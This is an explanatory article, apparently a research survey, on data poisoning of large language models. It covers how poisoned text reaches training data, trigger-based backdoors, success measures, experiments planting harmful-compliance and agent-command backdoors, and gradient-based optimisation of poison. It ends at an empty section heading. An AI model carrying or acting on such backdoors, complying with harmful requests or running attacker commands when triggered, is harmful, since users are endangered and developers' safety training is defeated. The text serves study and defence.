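# Data poisoning attacks on large language models: the limits of gradients, and attacks based on embeddings and rewards

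## What data poisoning of a language model is

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds items to a model's training data, or alters items already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives nearly the same definition in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. In 2017, researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in training pictures and so taught a network to misread signs that carried them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts this as the first poisoning of a deep neural network.

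Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give attackers more opportunities because they train on far more text than anyone can read, much of it written by strangers. In its wider sense, data poisoning also includes poisoned documents that a model looks up while it answers a question.

### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. During training, the model receives real text, and an algorithm computes an error, or loss, that is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly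 to reduce the error.

The gradient gives the direction of the shift. For each parameter, it is the rate at which the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Take a model with a single parameter w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. Let w be 3, and let the training example be x = 2, y = 10. The model predicts 6, and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The derivative of the error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so increasing w slightly lowers the error. Subtracting a tenth of the derivative from w raises w to 4.6, which brings the prediction to 9.2 and the error to 0.64. Training a language model repeats this step with billions of parameters, and a poisoned example changes them by the same arithmetic as a clean one.

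An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, by which a model represents a token or a whole text. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model maps each input token to a vector, computes an output vector, and compares it with the vectors of all the tokens in its vocabulary to pick the next one. In an example with invented numbers, "doctor" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), "nurse" (0.8, 0.2) and "gravel" (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.74 for doctor and nurse, but 0.18 for doctor and gravel. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, which the model learns during training. Vectors from a model's inner layers are also called hidden representations. Two texts can have embeddings that are close together without sharing a word, which makes embeddings useful for search and also useful to attackers.

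### Where outsiders' data enters

Few developers publish everything their models train on. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets readers follow one model family's data from stage to stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token by training on 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to 9.7 billion with automatic filters and by removing duplicates, and used 3.15 billion in the final mix. A shorter stage called midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering.

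In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an outsider could get text into training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with planted text, then ran the copies through the filters that Olmo 3's developers had released. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the later checks for spam, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives about 0.13%, so an attempt on a random page has roughly a 1 in 750 chance of reaching the training data. Since a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough in some experiments, an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, which is feasible with automated posting.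 Advertisements would not work, because the archived text of a page does not contain them. The study simulated the attack with only one set of filters, and the true share may well be lower because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters trained on about 2.27 million pairs. About 83,000 of them use prompts from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between ordinary people and chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes how these people came to write training data by clicking through a notice that their data might be published or shared, then starting to chat. Ettinger and colleagues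 had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers to the WildChat prompts, so an outsider controls only the question. They also used WildChat as a sample of good text when they built the quality filter for web pages, so its users had a small influence on pretraining too. Other developers accept answers from outsiders as well as questions. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), by Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, lists public instruction sets, crowd workers and user interactions as routine sources.

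Alignment then trains the model towards answers that people prefer, using pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label that marks the better one. Some developers train a separate reward model on this preference data and use it to score the language model's answers. Others train the language model on the pairs directly, using direct preference optimisation. In the Olmo 3 data mix that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, WildChat supplies 30,248 of the 150,000 preference pairs, as well as 302,406 of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Attackers can also poison a model through public preference datasets, as Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-Venom*, or through the upvotes and downvotes of ordinary users, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*.

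Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The stages and their order vary between models. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 goes through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 has reinforcement learning before preference training, and one variant of Olmo 3 skips fine-tuning. An attacker who poisons an early stage therefore cannot be sure how later training will change the effect.

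Retrieval makes data poisoning possible even after training has ended. The application searches a collection of documents for passages close to the user's question, often by comparing embeddings, and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore influence the answer. In Xu and Parhi's illustration, a system names Bill Gates instead of Tim Cook as head of Apple because it has retrieved a planted text. Cruder attempts already happen in public. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), groups that spread false stories for AI systems to pick up once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One Reddit forum on the subject has 46,000 followers.

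### Triggers, backdoors and clean labels

A poisoned example is a training item that the attacker wrote, altered or chose, and the poison set is all the poisoned examples in one attack. The victim model is the model trained on them. In the most familiar design, each example pairs a trigger (a chosen condition in the input) with a target behaviour. A model that has learned this pairing has a backdoor, which means it shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and otherwise acts normally.

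Muhamed and colleagues write this compactly. Let τ be the operation that puts the trigger into a prompt x, and let y* be the target answer. A poison set of k examples is then

S = {(τ(x₁), y*), …, (τ(xₖ), y*)},

and the victim trains on the clean data C together with S. Their worked case is a model that refuses any request containing a certain phrase. Each poisoned example consists of an ordinary request with the phrase inserted, and a polite refusal as the answer. After fine-tuning, the model turns down every request that contains the phrase and answers the rest as before. A tester who does not know the phrase will probably notice nothing.

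*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers, and Muhamed and colleagues add conditions on meaning, such as requests of a certain type. A trigger that is an unusual phrase works only if someone types it, so NIST describes backdoors as attacks that require control over the test input as well as the training data. But if the trigger is any question about a political issue, innocent users set it off themselves. Fendley and colleagues allow for this with what they call an identity trigger, where the attacker leaves the input untouched.

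The most careful attackers use clean-label poison, in which each item looks correctly labelled to a person who checks it. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A crude attacker would insert the trigger into negative reviews and label them positive, which a person reading the data would notice. A clean-label attacker inserts it only into positive reviews, so every label is right, but the model may still learn to treat the trigger as a sign of praise. For a model that writes text, the answer serves as the label, so clean-label poison consists of prompts paired with answers that a person checking the data would accept.

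Attackers also have different goals. Some want to degrade the model's output, for instance by making it produce nonsense whenever a certain subject comes up, so that users get no help with that subject. Some want the model to do something specific when a trigger appears, such as write insecure code or comply with a harmful request that the developer had trained it to refuse. Others want to bias the model towards a claim, a brand or a political narrative, so that its output sways users the same way.

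Graf and colleagues tested this last aim by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small proportion of planted passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted side. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data shrank this 19-point gap to less than three points, and larger models kept less of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that attitudes can enter a base model through web comments, but rather weak evidence that they would reach users of a finished assistant. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, about two thirds of the planted claims survived this rewriting,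 while poison meant to produce gibberish did not.

### Prompt injection and edited weights

Data poisoning and prompt injection often appear under the same name. In prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction into the model's input at the time of use, for instance in a web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect normally ends once the text leaves the input, whereas poisoned training data changes the weights and affects every later conversation.

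NIST classifies tampering with retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection, while Xu and Parhi classify it as data poisoning. A sensible distinction is to call it data poisoning when the documents contain false content for the model to repeat, and prompt injection when they contain commands for it to follow.

The other related attack is model poisoning, in which the attacker edits the weights or the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also distinguishes weight tampering and backdoors in the network's architecture from the poisoning of training data. These attacks need far more control than a commenter or a crowd worker has. Papers use the terms inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found "poisoning" used for both data and model poisoning, and "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small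 share of the data. Results from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when the papers use the same terms.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients and read its embeddings. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers study it to learn how a system holds up against the worst case.

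More often the attacker has no access to the victim model but does have a similar one, such as a model with openly published weights. The attacker uses this proxy model to craft the poison, hoping it will also work on the victim. NIST's grey-box category covers such intermediate cases, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training set.

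An attacker with the least access can only submit data and test the result. Muhamed and colleagues call methods that work with this level of access oracle-only. The attacker learns only the success rate from each train-and-test run, and each run requires a complete fine-tuning on a candidate poison set. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service makes such runs possible without revealing any weights.

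Real outsiders may have less than that. The commenter in Graf and colleagues' work cannot see the code, data or weights and does not know which pages the crawler will visit, but can test their text on publicly released filters beforehand. Published attacks tend to assume the attacker has more. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

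### Which examples to plant

Whatever access attackers have, they can usually place only a limited number of examples. Researchers usually test an attack by fixing the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, choosing those examples at random, and measuring how often the attack succeeds on new inputs. This assumes that it doesn't matter which examples are chosen. Muhamed and colleagues checked that assumption in three backdoor settings on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They changed only which poisoned examples they used, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

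An attacker who can plant only a limited number of examples needs to find the ones that work best, but can't test every combination. A pool of 900 candidates contains about 10²¹ different sets of nine. Each set would need its own train-and-test run, and an attacker can practically do only a few hundred. How the attacker chooses examples also matters to defenders, because a model that passes a test against random poison may still be broken by a well-chosen set of the same size.

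## How many poisoned examples a simple attack needs, and how success is measured

In the simplest attack, the attacker writes examples in which the target behaviour follows the trigger and mixes them into the training data, without any selection or optimisation. A more elaborate method is worth the extra effort only if it achieves more than this with the same number of examples, or as much with fewer. To judge that, researchers need to know how many examples the simple attack takes and agree on what counts as success.

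### Measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of held-out test inputs on which the poisoned model shows the target behaviour. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average. Let M be the poisoned model, x₁ to xₘ the test inputs with the trigger in place, and F a function that scores each answer from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1 (the full behaviour). Then

ASR = (F(M(x₁)) + … + F(M(xₘ))) / m.

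For a classifier, F only checks the label. For free text, researchers search the answer for a certain string or have another model judge it. Both this choice and the number of attempts can change the result. Some researchers let the model answer each prompt 32 times and count a success if the behaviour appears at least once. A model that misbehaves in 5% of attempts would score about 81%, because 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

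A model can have a high attack success rate without having a backdoor. If the attack is meant to make the model switch to German after a trigger, a model that always writes German scores 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger, and it measures how precisely the model has learned to recognize the trigger.

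Perplexity suits attacks that make a model produce gibberish. It measures how unpredictable a text is. If a text has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

When every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

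Two further measures of an attack are efficiency and persistence. Fendley and colleagues call an attack efficient if it reaches a high success rate at a low poison rate, which is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. Persistence is the success rate after someone has changed the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also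 trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained three models per number of documents with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no visible protection.

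Each percentage is the poisoned share of the training tokens. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, the share earlier work had assumed.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share filled by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
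|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, such as 250, larger models are easier targets because their larger training datasets offer more places to plant them. Larger models would be safer if the attack needed a fixed percentage of the dataset, because attackers would have to plant more documents as the dataset grew.

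Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison by so much clean text. Another likely reason the poison remains effective is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn what it was taught to produce after it.

The share of training data that is poisoned still matters when the attacker wants to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text with no trigger. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, grew with the poison rate ε as Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and did not measure attack success, so their result doesn't conflict with Souly and colleagues' result.

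### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues ran lower-compute experiments on Pythia, an open model family whose developers released saved states from throughout training. They continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point, adding poisoned examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how much poison each poisoned batch contained (a batch is the group of examples processed before each weight update) and how often these batches occurred. Overall poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but attacks had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

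The number of poisoned examples needed rose when the poison was concentrated in few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poison, so packing many examples into one update wastes most of them. In a further test that fits this explanation, they trained three saved states of Pythia, from early, middle and late in pretraining, on batches of only poison. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had seen. Each batch holds 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples. The "near-constant number" therefore applies to poison scattered thinly through the data, which is how poison posted on the web would be spread.

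The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, so that the model would not learn to comply with everything. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent.

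They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. To describe how success depends on the number of poisoned examples k and the size of the dataset n, they fitted the curve

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ).

Success stays constant as n grows only if 0.9ᵏ × ln(n/2) stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln(n/2) from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples offset that increase. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would fit the same data, so the curve summarizes these runs but may not hold for others.

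The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 training examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The victim normally chooses the learning rate, so an attacker who knows only the size of the dataset can't work out how many poisoned examples are needed.

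### Fading under clean training

A backdoor can weaken if training continues without poison. Souly and colleagues trained several poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attacks' success rates all started near 100% and declined slowly, at speeds that depended on how the poison had been spread. With only three such cases, they draw no conclusion about which arrangement lasts longest. Clean accuracy stayed high throughout. Near-trigger accuracy had dropped somewhat in the runs with fully poisoned batches, but it recovered quickly during clean training. An attacker may therefore benefit from poisoning the data early, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to notice.

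Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked even faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, so a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does has a harder task.

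Souly and colleagues measured the 72 models at the end of pretraining, before any training to make them assistants. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which does limited harm. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and all the models trained on little text for their size by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, some 40 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model in this experiment. The results are strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share for simple backdoors, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could compromise a finished assistant.

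### Harmful actions by agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer, through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data.

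Hu and colleagues found that poison stating the rule in ordinary prose worked better than demonstrations of it. The demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the command. The prose took the form of technical notes and similar documents. At 4 billion parameters, with a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the finished agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 3.2% of test prompts after training on demonstrations and 92.7% after training on prose. On single attempts, the prose version reached 50.9%. With an artificial string as the trigger, the figures over 32 attempts were 0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for prose.

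Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. They suggest that prose teaches something closer to a fact, which the model can still use after that training changes how it responds. Whatever the reason, demonstrations are a weak baseline for attacks that have to survive further training, and an optimised attack that beats them there may not beat the best simple attack.

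With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate here was zero at every model size, and with 2,500 it never exceeded 1.7% in a finished agent. Each setting was run only once, and results varied a great deal between seeds even at the full 0.1% share, so the results don't establish whether the number or share of poisoned documents matters more for this behaviour. They do show that 250 documents are too few for some targets. At the 0.13% chance per attempt that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, while placing the roughly 500,000 that made up the 0.1% share in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take nearly 400 million.

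Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the threshold depends on the behaviour being planted. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden action by an agent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when an intermediate share of the data was poisoned and almost absent when all of it was. This may be because a model trained only on poisoned examples can link the behaviour to the whole task and ignore the trigger, whereas clean examples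 teach it that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

### Ten examples for one task

Some attack goals need far fewer poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mix. The attack uses no trigger phrase. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and wants the model to include a certain year, animal, place or name in the result. Sun and colleagues also measured the spillover rate, the share of answers to other tasks that contain the planted item.

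The average success rate across all 12 models and 16 versions of the attack was 38.8%. With the version that worked best against each one, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%. The average is the better guide to what an attacker could expect without testing, because the higher figure is based on only the best of 16 results for each model. Spillover averaged 0.47%, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the attack.

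Average success rose from 26.0% to 57.7% when each of the ten poisoned examples mentioned a fixed item five times instead of once. When the attacker wanted any year from a set list, the ten examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned the category and not just the items. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen. With a single mention, success fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. On two other writing tasks, average success was only 22.0% and 12.3%. In a small test on one of these tasks, 20 poisoned examples (about 2% of the data) worked better than 10, and in one version success rose from 4.8% to 28.6%.

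These results come mostly from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights, average attack success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments a lower learning rate alone raised the number of poisoned examples needed, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations. The benchmark also cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because it always used 1,000 clean examples.

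### Larger models

Before anyone had systematically compared the number of poisoned examples with their share of the training data, the main question about scale was whether larger models were easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One set taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught a political bias, and the third taught a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

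Larger models learned the harmful compliance and the bias more readily. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, the larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below 0.5%. They also gave every model the same amount of clean data, whereas developers usually train larger models on more.

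Later results disagree. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and attack success. With the natural trigger and poison written as prose, success against Hu and colleagues' agents rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues found no change with size, but their larger models were also trained on more clean text. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example and the extra clean text slightly dilutes its effect, the two effects could cancel out, and all of these findings except Sun and colleagues' would be consistent.

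### What studies leave out

Comparisons like these are difficult because studies measure different things. Among the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 39 deal with how hard the poison is to detect in a model's inputs or outputs, 35 with whether the attack survives defences, 28 with efficiency, 23 with survival under further fine-tuning, and 15 with clean-label poison. A success rate of 90% means little without the number of poisoned examples, the training method and the number of attempts per prompt, and it may not hold after further training. Muhamed and colleagues found that poison sets of the same size can differ widely in success, so a single random set can misrepresent the baseline.

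## Poisoning as an optimisation problem solved with gradients

An attacker can use gradients to optimise poisoned examples instead of just writing them and hoping they work. Training lowers a model's error by following a gradient with respect to its parameters. The attacker instead takes a gradient with respect to the poisoned example, which measures how a small change to it would change the trained model, and then alters the example in the direction that helps the attack. This is difficult because the poison affects the model only through training, so the gradient has to be computed through the training run.

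### The attacker's problem in symbols

As before, C is the clean data and S the poison set. Let θ be the model's parameters. The victim minimises a training loss, L_train. The attacker chooses another loss, L_adv, which is small when the model behaves as the attacker wants. For a backdoor, L_adv could be the model's loss on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with the target answer. The attacker's problem is then

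choose S to minimise L_adv(θ\*(S)), where θ\*(S) is the θ that minimises L_train(C ∪ S; θ).

This is bilevel optimisation, in which the value of a solution to the outer problem depends on the solution to an inner one. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) traces the idea to economic models of the 1930s, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses its best response. In data poisoning, the attacker is the leader, and the victim responds by training on the poisoned data.

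By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the poison is

∇_S L_adv = (∂θ\*/∂S)ᵀ ∇_θ L_adv.

The second factor is an ordinary gradient of the finished model. The first describes how the trained parameters shift when the poison changes, and there is no direct formula for it. But at the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the poison has changed and the model has trained again. Differentiating the condition ∇_θ L_train = 0 with respect to S therefore gives

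H (∂θ\*/∂S) + M = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. M contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how a change in the poison alters the training gradient. Solving for ∂θ\*/∂S and substituting gives

∇_S L_adv = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L_adv.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A poisoned example moves the parameters much further where the training loss is flat than where it curves steeply. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining, use the same inverse.

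### A model that is a mean

In the simplest case the model is a single number θ, the mean of its training data. There are 99 clean points at 0 and one poisoned point at z, and the attacker wants the mean to be 1. The training loss is half the sum of the squared distances from θ to the points. Its derivative is 100θ − z, so training ends at θ\* = z/100.

The Hessian is 100 and the mixed derivative M is −1. If the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 1)², its derivative is θ − 1, and the formula gives

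dL_adv/dz = −(−1) × (1/100) × (z/100 − 1) = (z − 100)/10,000.

At z = 0 the gradient is −0.01. It is negative, so increasing z helps the attacker, and it stays negative until z reaches 100, where the mean is exactly 1. It is small because z is averaged with 99 clean points, so changing z barely moves the mean.

Suppose the victim discards any point above 10. The attacker follows the gradient as before but has to stop at z = 10, where the mean is only 0.1. A single point can't raise it any further. To bring the mean to 1, the attacker would need 11 points at 10, since 110/110 = 1. Real attacks involve the same trade-off, in which the attacker needs more poisoned examples when each one has to be less extreme.

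### Reversing the training run

Until 2017, researchers applied the inverse-Hessian formula to models such as linear regression and support vector machines, whose training problem has a single minimum that a computer can find precisely. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains why the formula fails for neural networks. With p parameters, storing the Hessian takes memory proportional to p² and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. The paper's test network had about 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have some 200 billion entries and fill about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Solving a system of equations instead of computing the inverse avoids storing the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and developers stop training neural networks well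 before that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore replaced the inner problem with the steps that the victim actually takes. Training becomes a sequence of T updates, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_train(θₜ), where η is the learning rate. The attacker starts at the last step and works backwards with two running quantities. One, a, is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the current parameters. The other, b, starts at zero and accumulates the derivative with respect to the poison. At each step back,

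b ← b − η Mᵀa, then a ← a − η Ha.

The sweep requires no matrix inverse, and the product Ha needs only two gradient computations, one at θ and one at a point slightly away from θ in the direction of a. If H stayed constant and the steps were small, a long enough sweep would give the same answer as the inverse-Hessian formula, because η(I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …) equals H⁻¹.

The sweep requires the parameters at every step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recomputed them by running the updates in reverse, adding back what each step had subtracted. For plain gradient descent this is only approximate, because undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the parameters being recovered.

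They tested the method on a collection of emails, training spam filters on 100 at a time. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear filters and to 25% for a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled a linear classifier's error. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3% but barely affected the network with 450,000 parameters. The researchers cautiously suggested that deep networks might resist poisoning better.

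### Looking a few steps ahead

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) showed that deep networks were vulnerable after all, at least to a narrower attack. The attack aimed to make a network misclassify one particular photograph, for instance to label a certain bird as a dog. It used clean-label poison, which in this example means correctly labelled pictures of dogs with changes too slight for a person to notice.

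They gave up on differentiating through the whole training run and looked only two steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇L_train(C ∪ S; θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇L_train(C ∪ S; θ₁)

The attacker then changes the poison in the direction that lowers L_adv(θ₂). Muñoz-González and colleagues had looked 60 to 200 steps ahead.

In the example of the mean, such a shortcut can cause a large error. Suppose each training step moves θ a tenth of the way to its final value. Starting from the clean model at 0, two steps cover 19% of the distance. An attacker who mistook this for the end of training would pick z ≈ 526, and the finished model would have a mean of 5.26. The gradient has the right direction but the wrong size. If z may not exceed 10, however, the mistake makes no difference, because an attacker would choose z = 10 with or without the shortcut. Clean-label attacks on images work under similarly tight limits,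 which may partly explain why a short look-ahead suffices.

Huang and colleagues give other reasons. Most of the gradient comes from the first few steps, and numerical errors grow with each further step. A precise gradient through one run also fits the poison to that run, whereas the victim starts from different random parameters and sees the data in a different order. For this reason, poison made with a single proxy network failed on new networks. They therefore averaged the gradient over 24 proxies, each at a different stage of training. After each change to the poison, every proxy trained for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), and those that had finished started again from new random parameters.

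The evaluation used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. With 1% of the training images poisoned, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The victim models were trained from scratch, a setting in which no earlier clean-label attack had worked. Some of the poison also transferred to Google's commercial image-training service, which reveals nothing about its models. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack on that service worked more than 15% of the time.

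### Matching the direction of gradients

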